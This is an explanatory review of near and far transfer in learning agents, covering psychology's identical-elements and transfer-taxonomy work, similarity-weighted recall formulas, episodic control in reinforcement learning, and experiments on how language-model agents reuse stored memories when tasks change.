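# Near and far transfer in learning agents: recall by similarity and shared relational structure

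## Near transfer, far transfer and unfamiliar contexts

Transfer of learning is the effect of learning in one situation on behavior in another. Psychologists have run experiments on it in people since the start of the twentieth century. Artificial intelligence researchers now study it in learning agents, which are programs that choose actions, observe the results and adjust. In *Flexible Prefrontal Control over Hippocampal Episodic Memory for Goal-Directed Generalization*, Zheng, Wolf and colleagues (2025) trained an agent in four-by-four grid mazes with a hidden reward. A fixed list of numbers marks each maze, much as wallpaper might mark a room.

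When the agent returns to a maze it has already explored, it has seen the maze's list of numbers before, so it can look up what happened last time and go straight to the reward. Now suppose it enters a maze with a new list, where the reward is on the same square as in one of the earlier mazes. The agent already has a memory that would take it there, but the new list does not resemble the one stored with that memory, and the closest match may well come from a maze where the reward was somewhere else.

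In the familiar maze, the agent shows near transfer, which is the use of earlier learning in a situation that resembles the one where it was learned. The disguised maze requires far transfer, which is the use of earlier learning in a situation that looks different but shares the same underlying relations. In the experiment, a single fixed calculation links the disguised maze's list of numbers to the old maze's list, so an agent that had learned the calculation could find the right memory.

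### Surface, structure and context

Surface features are properties of the individual things in a situation, such as colour, wording, names, or the numbers that mark a maze. Relational structure is how those things relate to one another, regardless of what they are, such as one square lying two steps left of another or one quantity growing as another shrinks. Far transfer is possible because surface features and relational structure can vary separately.

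"Context" is harder to define, and LaFollette, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Task, person, and experiential characteristics drive the transfer of learning*, attribute part of the long disagreement over transfer to its different meanings. Memory researchers often mean the physical surroundings, such as being on land or under water. Educational researchers frequently mean how similar the materials or the mental operations are, and in work on rule learning the word can mean the rule currently in force. For a learning agent, a workable definition is the set of features it can use to tell which situation it is in.

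An agent's episodic memory is a store of particular past experiences, such as its visits to earlier mazes, that it can look up individually. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes episodic memory from stored facts and skills in agents built on language models. To search this memory, a program needs a measure of similarity, which it usually gets from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an item, so the program can compute distances between items. Wu, Meder and Schulz (2025), in *Unifying Principles of Generalization*, trace the idea of representing similarity as distance to psychologists of the 1950s, who represented stimuli as points in a geometric space where greater distance meant greater dissimilarity. Recall by similarity means retrieving the stored experiences whose embeddings are closest to that of the present situation.

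A situation is out-of-distribution if it is unlike the data or situations the agent trained on. A situation can be unlike anything in episodic memory without being out-of-distribution, though writers often confuse the two. For example, if an agent has practised in thousands of mazes, each with a list of randomly drawn numbers, the next list will differ from every list in its memory but still be typical of its training.

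Earlier experience can also make an agent perform worse than it would have without it. This is called negative transfer, and *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* lists it among the problems of agents whose memory grows while their tasks change.

### Identical elements

Around 1900 many educators believed that the mind was a set of faculties, such as attention and memory, and that exercising a faculty on any material strengthened the whole faculty. On that view, Latin was good training for nearly everything. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested this idea by training people on a narrow task and measuring them on related tasks before and after. In one experiment, people practised estimating the areas of rectangles and were told the true area after each guess. With one exception, they then improved more on shapes like the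 practised ones than on other shapes. In another experiment, people practised marking every word on a page that contained both e and s. According to the historical survey *Cognitive Psychology and Situated Learning*, this practice improved performance more on pairs that kept one of the two letters, such as e and r, than on pairs that kept neither, such as a and n.

Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task probably carries over to another only where the two have "identical elements". In Thorndike's later example, addition helps with multiplication because multiplication is largely addition.

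In the original account, identical elements could include ideas and habits as well as surface features. One person in the area experiment had apparently noticed a tendency to guess too low and corrected for it with every shape, and Thorndike and Woodworth counted that habit of correction as an identical element. This broad definition lets the theory cover far transfer, since two situations that look nothing alike may still have a rule in common. It also makes the theory much harder to refute, because nobody can list the elements of a task in advance.

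*Cognitive Psychology and Situated Learning* also describes an early challenge, an experiment that Judd published in 1908. Schoolboys threw darts at an underwater target, whose apparent position was shifted by refraction. Judd explained refraction to half of them, which at first made no significant difference. When the depth of the water changed, the boys who had heard the explanation did considerably better. Presumably the others had learned to adjust their aim for one depth, while the instructed boys had some understanding of how depth affects the target's apparent position. Psychologists later called such knowledge a schema, a stored description of relations that leaves out the particular things related.

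### Why "far" is not one distance

A century of experiments did not settle whether far transfer happens in people. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn*, attributed this to comparisons of "apples and oranges" and proposed a taxonomy that classifies each study on nine dimensions.

Three of the dimensions concern the content of what transfers. The learned skill may be anything from a fixed procedure to a general principle. The performance change is whatever the experimenter measures, for instance speed, accuracy or the choice of approach. Memory demands depend on whether the learner only has to carry out a procedure, or must also recall it and recognise that it applies. The remaining six concern context. For a student who learned something in a physics lesson, alone and on paper, they might run like this:

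| Dimension of context | A small change | A large change |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge domain | Another physics problem | A problem in economics |
| Physical context | The classroom next door | A workshop |
| Temporal context | The same afternoon | Ten years later |
| Functional context | Another school exercise | A household repair |
| Social context | Working alone again | Working in a large team |
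| Modality | Another written question | A task done by hand |

Distance on one row can't be converted into distance on another. A student who solves the identical problem ten years later has transferred far in time but not in subject matter, and the reverse is true of one who applies the physics to economics the same afternoon. An average would not describe either case, so Barnett and Ceci call it misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer. They found substantial evidence for transfer under some conditions, but for many key questions nobody had tested the critical conditions.

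Several of the context dimensions describe the learner's surroundings, and a test can be far on those while its wording stays the same. The disguised maze is far in another sense, which concerns appearance and relations, and researchers use contradictory labels for this kind of transfer. *Fostering clinical reasoning in physiotherapy* tested students on cases with a new patient's story but the same treatment, and called success near transfer. Zheng and colleagues use the term far transfer for much the same thing, a mathematics puzzle that looks unfamiliar but has a familiar structure. Anyone who compares success rates between such studies has to look at the test materials first.

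One solution is to rank tests by what they still share with the original problem. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Generalization Spectrum*, using 64 programming problems and a small language model. The model learned either by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for correct programs) or from a related solved problem placed in its prompt. The two methods had similar success rates on the original problems, 0.71 and 0.65. The table gives their success rates on the other problems, alongside those of the model with neither method.

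| Test problem | Similarity of wording to the original | Same algorithm category | No help | Solved problem in prompt | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same problem, new programming language | 1.00 | 100% | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Same problem, new story | 0.51 | 100% | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Different problem, same category | 0.37 | 100% | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Problem chosen without regard to the original | 0.35 | 17% | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.34 |

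Which method works better depends on the transfer distance. The solved example works much better when the story is new, but it does harm when the problem is different, which is negative transfer. The researchers picked the matching example themselves, so the model never had to find the right memory, and the task's memory demands were low in Barnett and Ceci's taxonomy. Zhang and colleagues count the new story as near transfer, but it is far transfer when judged by surface similarity and shared relations.

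The problems in the bottom two rows are almost equally unlike the originals in wording and differ mainly in whether they belong to the same algorithmic category as the originals. If the shared category explained the gains from reinforcement learning, they should have been larger on problems that shared it. Instead, the gain was 0.08 on those problems and 0.12 on problems chosen without regard to the original. Reinforcement learning probably improved programming in general, or else the category is too coarse to capture the relations that matter.

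Another weakness of a distance scale is that it gives two tasks the same distance in both directions, while transfer between them is often unequal. *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games* (2026) compared pairs of tasks by how similarly training on each one changed a model. Similarity was high both in a pair where training on each task helped the other and in a pair where it harmed the other. Similarity was low where transfer was strong in only one direction.

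### Three kinds of change

A situation can be new in at least three ways, and discussions of "novel" situations often fail to say which is meant.

A problem may look new but contain familiar relations, as in the disguised maze or the programming problem with a new story. In principle, the shared structure can then supply the whole answer, but the learner still has to find that structure. According to *A Special Issue Introduction*, on educational uses of cognitive psychology, this requires being able to reason about how the examples relate and knowing when to do so.

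In other cases, each relation is familiar but the combination is new. For example, an agent may have learned in some mazes that the reward lies opposite the entrance, and in others that a door opens only to a key of its own colour. In a maze with both arrangements, shared structure helps with each part, but the agent has to combine the parts because no single memory contains the whole plan. People seem good at this. Wu and colleagues give the example of a traveller who rushes through a foreign airport and can still predict roughly where the gate will be. They contrast this with a computational model of the brain's maps, which can apply a learned structure to new environments but cannot infer an entirely new structure.

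Finally, the relations themselves may be new. If the reward jumps to another square after every step, knowledge of mazes with fixed rewards will not help a learner find it, and a learner that assumes the reward is fixed can do worse than a beginner. *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules* (2026) reports both help and harm from the same kind of learning, in a puzzle whose rule the learner must work out. When the system represented the puzzle in terms of objects, learning one rule mostly helped with rules from related families but systematically hurt with rules whose relations were incompatible. Under another representation, the system relied on habits tied to particular positions, and transfer was erratic. A better grasp of relations therefore brought both benefits and more predictable harm.

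So shared structure can solve transfer when the surface is new but the relations are old, and can partly solve it when the combinations are new. When the relations are new, a learner can at most carry over something more general, such as a good way of exploring, and the ability to notice that the old pattern no longer works.

### The claim in two halves

Zheng and colleagues generalise from their mazes that when the present context is similar to past ones, an agent can manage near transfer by recalling the most similar memories, "in any feature space". When the context is dissimilar, they say, generalisation is difficult, and the agent must model the underlying structure that relates the present situation to the relevant memories.

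Similar contexts call for similar actions only if the relations have stayed the same, and a familiar appearance doesn't guarantee that. LaFollette and colleagues had 241 adults play a computer game in which the colours and sizes of moving targets indicated properties such as speed and value. In one version these meanings never changed, and in the other they changed every 50 moves. Switching to the changeable version disrupted performance, even though a key on the screen always showed the current meanings. This shows that a situation can look much as it did before and still call for a different action, though it doesn't prove that the earlier practice did net harm.

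The second half depends on the phrase "in any feature space". An embedding does not have to record surface features. If training can produce an embedding that places the disguised maze right next to the maze it copies, then recall by similarity will retrieve the correct memory, and the same search that produces near transfer will produce far transfer. The agent would still depend on a model of the relation between the two mazes, but that model would be in the embedding. The dispute would then be about how an agent learns such an embedding and how far beyond its training the embedding still works.

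## How recall by similarity works, and where it stops working

Recall by similarity follows the same four steps whatever embedding an agent uses. The agent embeds its present situation, compares that embedding with those stored alongside its memories, weights each memory by how well it matches, and acts on the weighted result.

### The recall formula

Each memory has a key, which is the address under which the agent stores it, and a value, which is the content the agent will want back. To search, the agent computes a query vector and compares it with every key. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, liken the keys to the index of a book, which helps a reader find the right page but contains none of the page's text. Because keys and values are separate, a designer can choose keys that are easy to tell apart and values that preserve detail.

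In their simplest maze experiment, Zheng and colleagues used the agent's raw observation, including the maze's list of numbers, as both key and query. The value was the state of the agent's short-term memory at the end of a visit, which reflected where it had been and where it had found the reward.

Write q for the query, kᵢ for the key of memory i, vᵢ for its value, and s(q, kᵢ) for the similarity between the query and that key. The weight of memory i is

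wᵢ = exp(β · s(q, kᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(β · s(q, kⱼ))

and the recalled content is the weighted sum of all the values:

recalled value = Σᵢ wᵢ vᵢ

The weights are set by the softmax function, which divides by the sum over all memories so that the weights add up to 1. The number β controls how strongly the weights favour the best match. When β is zero, every memory counts equally and the agent recalls the average of everything it has stored. As β grows, the weight on the closest memory approaches 1.

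The similarity is often a dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. If both vectors have length 1, the squared distance between them is 2 minus twice their dot product, so the key with the highest dot product is also the closest.

Gershman and colleagues treat this formula as one of a family whose members differ in how they measure similarity and how they turn similarities into weights. Transformers, the neural networks behind language models, measure similarity in their attention layers with a dot product divided by the square root of the vectors' dimension, then use a softmax to turn the results into weights. Giving all the weight to the best match is ideal when the query contains no noise, but a small disturbance to the query can then switch the recall to an entirely different memory. Spreading the weight over several memories makes recall more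 stable but mixes those memories together.

Some systems in this family have no separate memory store. Gershman and colleagues review a proof that a linear layer of a neural network, trained by gradient descent, computes a sum of this kind over all its training examples. The keys are the past inputs, the values are the error signals that followed them, and each value is weighted by the dot product of its key with the present input. In a deep network, those inputs come from earlier layers that also change during training, so the comparison takes place in an embedding the network has learned.

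### Versions in psychology, games and language-model agents

Nearest-neighbour prediction is the limiting case in which the closest memory gets all the weight and the agent copies that memory's answer. A common variant gives equal weight to the k closest memories and none to the rest.

Psychologists reached much the same formula by studying how people generalise. In 1987 Roger Shepard proposed that the probability of extending a response from one stimulus to another falls exponentially with the distance between them in a psychological space. Wu and colleagues explain that he derived this from uncertainty about the extent of a "consequential region", the part of the space where stimuli have the same consequence. For example, someone who has eaten one edible mushroom does not know how different another can be and still be edible, but a very similar one is the most likely to be safe.

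Robert Nosofsky's generalized context model applies this idea to categories. In an exemplar model like this one, a person stores individual examples and classifies a new item by its similarity to them. *Prototype or Exemplar Representations in the 5/5 Category Learning Task* sets out the calculation. The distance between two items is the attention-weighted sum of their differences on each dimension, multiplied by a sensitivity parameter. Similarity is exp(−distance). In the basic version, the probability of choosing category A is the summed similarity to the stored A examples, divided by the summed similarity to all stored examples.

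Suppose a new item lies at distance 1 from two examples of A and at distance 2 from one example of B. The probability of choosing A is then 2e⁻¹ / (2e⁻¹ + e⁻²), or 0.84. The recall formula gives the same number if each A example has the value 1, each B example has the value 0, and the similarity score is minus the distance. A prototype model stores only the average of each category. *Capturing human categorization of natural images* puts both models in a single framework, where they differ only in whether a person compares the new item with every remembered member of a category or with the category's average.

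In reinforcement learning, the counterpart is episodic control, where an agent estimates an action's value from remembered outcomes. In *Model-Free Episodic Control* (2016), Blundell, Uria and colleagues gave an agent one table per action. Each entry held an embedding of a situation and the highest return (total later reward) the agent had obtained by taking that action there. In a new situation, the agent averaged the returns of the k nearest entries in each table and took the action with the highest average. *Memory-Efficient Episodic Control Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Online k-means* (2019) describes the general method as weighted nearest-neighbour regression.

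On five Atari video games, between 10% and 60% of the agent's lookups found an exact match, so much of its success could have come from repeating actions that had worked before. The harder test used three-dimensional mazes with random starting positions, where fewer than 0.1% of lookups matched exactly. The agent still learned quickly to walk towards apples, which shows that averaging over similar stored experiences helped. A conventional learner later overtook it on that task with a more efficient strategy.

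*Neural Episodic Control* (Pritzel, Uria and colleagues, 2017) replaced the fixed embedding with a neural network trained on the game's rewards. For each action, the agent searched up to 500,000 memories for the 50 nearest and weighted them by the inverse of their squared distance. Each memory stored the reward collected over the next 100 steps plus an estimate of later reward. The agent could write a new memory immediately, so it could reuse a successful move without waiting for the network's slow updates.

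The table gives median scores across 57 Atari games, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a human player's score. The deep Q-network is a standard learner without episodic lookup, and prioritised replay is an improved way of training it.

| Frames of play | Neural Episodic Control | Model-free episodic control | Deep Q-network | Deep Q-network with prioritised replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
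| 1 million | 16.7 | 12.8 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| 4 million | 36.0 | 26.6 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| 10 million | 54.6 | 45.4 | 15.7 | 22.4 |
| 40 million | 83.3 | 61.9 | 52.7 | 89.0 |

Episodic lookup had a large early advantage, but it had disappeared by 40 million frames, about 185 hours of play. Each agent practised and played the same game, so the scores measure how fast it could reuse experience from that game. *Episodic Memory Deep Q-Networks* (2018) criticised both episodic methods for generalising poorly and proposed combining episodic tables with a conventional network.

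Agents built on language models usually search text. According to *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026), a typical agent first filters its memories by properties such as age or task, then searches the embeddings of those that remain, ranks the results and puts the best ones into the model's prompt. The search either includes a memory or leaves it out, and the language model combines the included memories as it reads. This step can also fail, because the model may overlook a retrieved memory or, as *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* warns, apply an old strategy where its conditions no longer hold.

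*Agentic Episodic Control* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines text search with episodic control. A language model describes the agent's situation in words, a fixed text encoder turns the description into an embedding, and the agent finds the single nearest memory and takes the action stored with it. Yang and colleagues argue that one neighbour is often enough because the descriptions bring situations that work alike close together. If so, transfer depends mostly on the language model's descriptions rather than on the search.

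### Why a nearby memory is enough

Recall by similarity works when the right answer changes gradually across the embedding space. Suppose that it changes by at most L for each unit of distance, that the nearest memory is d units away, and that the value stored there is wrong by e. Copying that value adds at most two errors. The stored value differs from the right answer for the old situation by e, and the right answer for the old situation differs from the right answer for the present one by at most L × d. Therefore

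error ≤ L × d + e

For a weighted average of several memories, the error is at most the weighted average of their separate bounds.

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 10, L is 4 and the stored value is wrong by 0.2. A memory at distance 0.1 gives an estimate within 0.6 of the truth. At distance 1, the error can reach 4.2. At distance 2.5, the bound is 10.2, which exceeds the range of returns, so any guess between 0 and 10 would satisfy it.

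The value stored in a memory can be wrong even when the memory is close to the new situation. The tables of Blundell and colleagues store the highest return seen, so in a game of chance a single lucky result remains the expected outcome. Averaging over more neighbours can cancel random errors of this kind, but it also includes more distant memories, for which L × d is larger.

The size of L depends on the embedding. Blundell and colleagues compressed screen images with a random projection, which roughly preserves distances between images, and expected this to suffice where small changes in the image mean small changes in return. Image distance can be a poor guide when lighting or wall textures change much of the image without affecting the return. The opposite problem arises when a few pixels determine the best action, because two almost identical screens then need different actions and L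 is very large. Pritzel and colleagues report that their trained embedding outperformed random projections most in games of this kind. Training on rewards can move apart situations that need different actions and bring together those that differ only in scenery.

If an agent can assume only that answers change gradually, a better way of weighting its memories won't help in a situation far from all of them. Once L × d exceeds the range of possible answers, every answer in that range is consistent with everything the agent remembers. The agent needs a further assumption about how situations relate. For example, an agent that has seen rewards of 1, 2 and 4 in successive rooms might infer that the reward doubles each time and expect 8 in the next, whereas a weighted average of the stored rewards can never be higher than 4. Wu and colleagues contrast similarity with explicit rules, which allow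 rapid transfer to new cases but are hard to learn because there are endlessly many candidates.

Collecting more memories shortens the distance to the nearest one, but the number needed to guarantee a close match grows exponentially with the dimension of the space. Suppose each coordinate runs from 0 to 1, and every situation must have a memory within 0.1 of it on every coordinate. Five evenly spaced memories are enough in one dimension and 25 in two, but ten dimensions require almost 10 million. Blundell and colleagues used 64 dimensions, where the same coverage would require more than 10⁴⁴ memories, and they stored at most a million per action.

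The agent could still work because the screens of one game occupy only a tiny part of the space of possible images. As a player moves through a corridor, the images vary in only a few ways, such as position and direction, even if each image is described by thousands of numbers. The relevant dimension is therefore the number of ways in which the situations the agent meets can vary. Memories can cover familiar situations densely, but a new kind of situation may lie anywhere in the rest of the space.

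### Two memories and a rotation

A store with two memories can show how disguise makes recall fail. Memory A has the key (1, 0) and records a target in the left corner of a maze. Memory B has the key (0, 1) and records a target in the right corner. Similarity is the dot product and β is 5, so each weight is proportional to exp(5 × dot product).

Suppose the agent returns to A's maze and the marker has changed slightly, to (0.9, 0.1). The dot product is 0.9 with A and 0.1 with B. The weight on A is e^4.5 / (e^4.5 + e^0.5), or about 0.98, so the agent correctly goes left.

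Now suppose A's maze appears with its marker rotated by a quarter-turn, as (0, 1). The target is still in the left corner. The dot product is 0 with A and 1 with B, so the agent recalls B with a weight of 0.99 and goes right, even though the correct memory is still stored intact.

The distance bound puts the error at zero here, because the nearest memory is at distance zero and its value is accurate for the maze where the agent stored it. The bound is wrong because its underlying assumption fails. The vector (0, 1) now stands for two mazes with different targets, and no finite L allows two different answers at the same point.

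Adjusting the attention weights in Nosofsky's model would not help either. The weights scale the distance along each dimension, but the rotated marker matches B's key on both, so its distance from B stays at zero whatever the weights. An agent that had learned the rotation could turn the query back to (1, 0) before searching, and it would then recall A with a weight of 0.99. It would also need some sign that it was in a rotated maze, because B's own maze has the same marker.

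### Weak matches in many dimensions

When keys and cues are long lists of random numbers, a disguised cue rarely matches the wrong key exactly. It is more likely to match no key well, because two vectors of length 1 pointing in random directions in D dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√D in size, which is 0.1 for 100 dimensions.

Suppose an agent has ten memories with random keys in 100 dimensions, and β is again 5. When a maze appears with its original marker, the dot product with the right key is 1 and the right memory gets a weight of about 0.94. If a random rotation disguises the marker, all ten dot products are small and the right memory gets a weight of 0.1 on average, the same as the others. The largest weight is usually around 0.2, so the agent recalls a blend of ten mostly unrelated mazes. If the values are target positions, their average will probably be near the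 middle of the maze, where there may never have been a reward.

Raising β to 100 usually gives one memory nearly all the weight, so recall no longer blurs memories together. But small accidental differences between the dot products determine which memory that is, and it is the right one in a tenth of cases.

Pritzel and colleagues chose weights that fall slowly with distance, so that recall would be less sensitive to small accidental differences in distance when every neighbour is far away. Suppose the two nearest memories are at distances 10 and 11. With a Gaussian measure of similarity, exp(−distance²/2), the nearer one gets a weight above 0.9999, although it is hardly any closer. With the inverse squared distance, which they preferred, the weights are 0.55 and 0.45. But the average still comes from two distant memories, and the agent receives it in the same form as an average of two close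 ones.

### When nothing relevant is stored

Softmax weights always add up to 1, so the agent recalls something even if nothing in the store is relevant. The weights depend only on the differences between similarity scores, so adding the same amount to every score leaves them unchanged. A memory can therefore get a weight of 0.99 even if it fits poorly, as long as the others fit much worse.

The two-memory store contains an example of each. A quarter-turn that takes A's marker from (1, 0) to (0, 1) takes B's marker to (−1, 0). B's rotated marker, used as a cue, has a dot product of −1 with A and 0 with B, so the agent recalls B with a weight of 0.99. This is correct only because A is an even worse match. The sum of the exponentials is very different in the two rotated cases, but the division removes this difference.

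| Situation | Cue | Dot product with A | Dot product with B | Memory recalled | Sum before division | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, slightly changed | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.1 | A, weight 0.98 | 91.7 | Yes |
| A, rotated | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | B, weight 0.99 | 149.4 | No |
| B, rotated | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 | B, weight 0.99 | 1.0 | Yes, by luck |

Psychologists use summed similarity as a measure of familiarity. *A multidimensional-scaling study of images from diverse everyday-object categories* describes an experiment in which 226 people studied 234 pictures and then judged which of 486 pictures they had seen before. In Nosofsky's model of this task, a picture's familiarity is its summed similarity to everything on the study list. An agent could compute the same sum and treat a low value as a sign that it has no relevant memory. It could also use Gaussian process regression, a statistical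 method that Wu and colleagues discuss. This method uses similarity to make a prediction and to estimate how uncertain that prediction is.

Both signals depend on the embedding, so they can detect a situation that is far from everything in memory, but not one that the embedding places close to the wrong memory. The rotated version of A has the highest familiarity in the table, yet it retrieves the wrong memory.

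In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, recalling irrelevant memories hurt performance. Agents that could use episodic memory took fewer unnecessary steps when they returned to a maze with its old marker. But in new mazes, they did worse than both agents without episodic memory and agents whose return visits always had disguised markers. Presumably agents in the disguised condition had learned to ignore their memories, while those that often benefited from recall relied on it in new mazes too.

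### What a gate on retrieval can repair

In follow-up experiments, Zheng and colleagues explored a gate, a mechanism that controls whether a retrieved memory influences the agent. A small network takes the agent's current short-term state as input and produces a number that multiplies the retrieved memory, so a value near zero shuts the memory out. This lets the agent recall nothing, which softmax weights alone do not allow. The agent can learn, for instance, to keep the gate closed while exploring a new maze.

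Gates differ in what they test. In Yang and colleagues' system, the agent consults its memory only when a language model judges that the choice of action could greatly change the outcome. Their agent learned two to six times as efficiently as other methods on five text-based tasks. That comparison doesn't isolate the gate's effect, since the agent also had richer descriptions of its situation and a language model to guide its exploration. The gate also tests how important a decision is, and the agent may have no useful memory for an important decision. *REM* (2026), a memory system for coding agents, instead withholds detailed memories until the agent shows signs of struggling.

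*CAVE-Mem* (Li, 2026) describes a system that checks lessons from past searches before using them. The system first answers a question without any lessons. A retrieved lesson may change that answer only if it suits the type of material, preserves the kind of answer the question calls for, stays within the evidence found, and belongs to a family of lessons that has helped on other data. For example, a lesson about counting can help when the evidence lists separate events but do harm when the question is how long something lasted. Li reports that this worked better than reusing lessons based on relevance alone in tests on long conversations, encyclopedia questions and stories.

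According to *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026), most methods pass a selected memory to the agent without explicitly testing whether its assumptions still hold. Extra processing does not always help. In *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), a study of coding agents, having a language model choose among retrieved memories or rewrite them worked less well across domains than plain embedding search.

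Even a perfect gate could only accept or reject the memories that the search returns. Li defines the usefulness of a memory as the agent's score with the memory minus its score without it, and a perfect gate would open only when this difference is positive. It would prevent all negative transfer from the returned memories, but when the search returns the wrong one, the agent could do no better than it does without memory.

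A realistic gate also makes mistakes. If the two-memory agent used a familiarity threshold of 50, the gate would let through the wrong memory for the rotated version of A and block the right one for the rotated version of B. A gate with better information might reject the wrong memory for A, but the agent would then search A's maze from scratch, even though the memory of the target was still in its store.

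## What language-model agents carry over from memory to changed tasks

A language model that recalls an old route could take only a shelf's location from the record and plan a new way there instead of copying the route, which an agent that averages stored values cannot do. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 measure how well language-model agents do this when the task has changed.

### The same warehouse from a new starting point

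*MemTransfer* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared six forms of memory for a simulated warehouse robot. The 100 test cases ranged from finding one item to visiting several in order and returning to the start. The robot received a camera image, its position and its heading, but no map. The same vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) chose every move, and its weights never changed.

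Every version of the robot had access to its last six steps. The baseline had only these, while the other five also had material from expert demonstrations of the tasks. The table shows the percentage of cases each version completed. The first two results columns are for one demonstration per task, and the last two are for four.

| Memory | What the model receives | Original start | New start | New start, four demonstrations | New start, four demonstrations, blocked route |
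|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No history | The last six steps only | 15.2 | 22.3 | 22.3 | 10.0 |
| Full-context | The recorded moves and selected images | 95.3 | 46.7 | 48.0 | 28.0 |
| Episodic | The moves that followed the most similar stored view | 100.0 | 51.7 | 66.0 | 37.0 |
| Summary | A text on item locations, landmarks and routes | 43.0 | 44.3 | 44.0 | 17.3 |
| Semantic | General advice on finding things and getting around | 15.0 | 19.7 | 17.0 | 4.3 |
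| Hybrid | The summary and the general advice | 39.0 | 38.0 | not tested | not tested |

The episodic version uses nearest-neighbour recall, giving the model up to six moves that followed the closest stored view, with their images. At the original start, the first view matches a stored one exactly, so the robot can succeed by repeating the recorded moves. When Tang and colleagues supplied the images without the moves, success fell from 100% to 49%.

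When the robot started from a new position, success fell by 48 or 49 points for both the full-context and episodic versions. Success with summaries hardly changed, because the items stay in the same places wherever the robot starts. Episodic memory still had the highest success, well above the baseline, so the old routes remained useful. Adding three demonstrations per task then raised its success by 14.3 points and that of the other forms by at most 1.3. This fits the distance bound, since a larger store is likely to contain a closer view.

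A second comparison kept the test at the original start and moved the start of the demonstration. Success with episodic memory was 96.3% when the demonstration began facing the opposite way, 90.0% when it began two to four metres away, and 43.0% when it began in a distant aisle. Success with full-context memory declined in the same order, to 33.7%. With the distant demonstration, summaries scored 45.7%, about the same as episodic memory.

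Blocking an aisle reversed the advantage of summaries. It made some of their routes wrong, whereas a new starting point left every statement in them true. Robots with summaries tried to enter the blocked squares in 80% of cases, compared with 65% for robots without any history, and completed only 15% of the cases in which they tried. Robots with either kind of recorded route completed about 30% of the cases in which they tried to enter those squares. The stored material stayed fixed during each test, so a robot that found an aisle blocked could not correct its summary.

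Results also depended on the type of task. In one type, the robot had to visit an object, go to a second object and then return to the first. With four demonstrations and a new starting point, the robot completed 93% of these cases using episodic memory and no more than 20% using any other form. But when it had to return to its own starting point, which differed from the one in the demonstrations, it completed only 22% using episodic memory.

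All the tests used one model in one familiar warehouse. The racks and items never moved, and no test changed the warehouse's appearance or took the robot to another building with the same layout. The changes tested were all within near transfer, yet they cut the success of the two best forms of memory by about half.

### Lessons from other kinds of programming

*Memory Transfer Learning* tested a larger change. A coding agent attempted six sets of tasks: competition problems, exercises in several programming languages, repairs to real software projects, command-line jobs, replications of scientific results, and machine-learning research. For each set, the agent's memory held only experience from the other sets. Before each task, the agent received the three memories whose embeddings were closest to its query.

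The researchers stored the same experience in four forms. Each score is the share of tasks that the agent, running on GPT-5-mini, solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Form of memory | What it contains | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.523 |
| Trajectory | Every command and its output | 0.534 |
| Workflow | A goal and the useful commands for reaching it | 0.538 |
| Summary | A paragraph on what happened and why | 0.546 |
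| Insight | A general lesson that names no particular files | 0.560 |

More general memories did better, but the differences are small. The scores imply about 490 tasks, so the agent solved about five more with raw trajectories than with no memory, and about 18 more with insights. Neighbouring rows differ by two to seven tasks, so chance could easily reverse their order. The gain from insights over no memory is more reliable, because two other models also improved, from 0.542 to 0.568 and from 0.483 to 0.501.

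To find out what had transferred, the researchers had a language model classify the cases that the agent solved only with insights. Most of the benefit came from working habits, such as inspecting the code before changing it, keeping to the required output format, making small edits and testing them. Algorithmic strategies accounted for 5.5%. In one case, the agent failed to repair Django, a framework for building websites, without memory. It succeeded after recalling, from a competition problem, a lesson about writing a few quick tests to check a fix.

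This counts as far transfer, because the two tasks look nothing alike and share a relation between a change, a test and its result. But nearly all programming tasks share that relation. The lesson helped the agent work carefully but contained nothing about how the Django problem resembled the competition problem. The share of algorithmic transfer may also be low because the memory was built from other kinds of task and seldom held a problem that needed the same algorithm.

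Plain embedding search did slightly better than more elaborate retrieval. With insights on three of the six sets, it scored 0.630, compared with 0.598 when a language model picked from the 20 closest memories, 0.608 when the model rewrote them, and 0.584 without memory. The researchers suggest that an agent can't easily predict at the start of a long task which knowledge it will need.

On the same three sets, with plain embedding search throughout, the average scores for the four forms of memory ranged from 0.600 to 0.630. Changing the form and changing the retrieval method each moved the average by about 0.03, so these scores don't establish that the form of a memory matters more than the method of retrieving it.

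### The right memories in the wrong format

*When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* gives stronger evidence that form matters, because its main comparison changed the form of the memories but not the search that retrieved them. The agents worked on 134 tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household jobs such as heating an object and putting it away. Before each task, the search retrieved ten records of successful past attempts.

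An agent running on a model with 14 billion parameters completed 72.4% of the tasks without these records and 20.1% with them. With a larger model of 72 billion parameters, the completion rate fell from 87.3% to 69.4%. The records were relevant and described successes, but they used an older format for the commands. Rewriting 19 of 877 lines into the current format raised the completion rates to 82.1% for the smaller model and 88.1% for the larger one.

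The length of the records can't explain the smaller model's failure. Cutting them from about 15,000 tokens (the units of text a model reads) to 2,000, without correcting the commands, raised its success only to 23.1%. The same cut recovered 11 points for the larger model, so length or irrelevant detail probably contributed to that model's failures. The smaller model's success rose to 79.9% when it used records it had collected itself in the current format.

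The old records described the right steps in the right order, and only the wording of some commands had changed. A person would probably have worked out the new commands after one or two error messages. The smaller agent apparently copied the old ones instead, so a minor surface difference caused negative transfer from otherwise useful experience.

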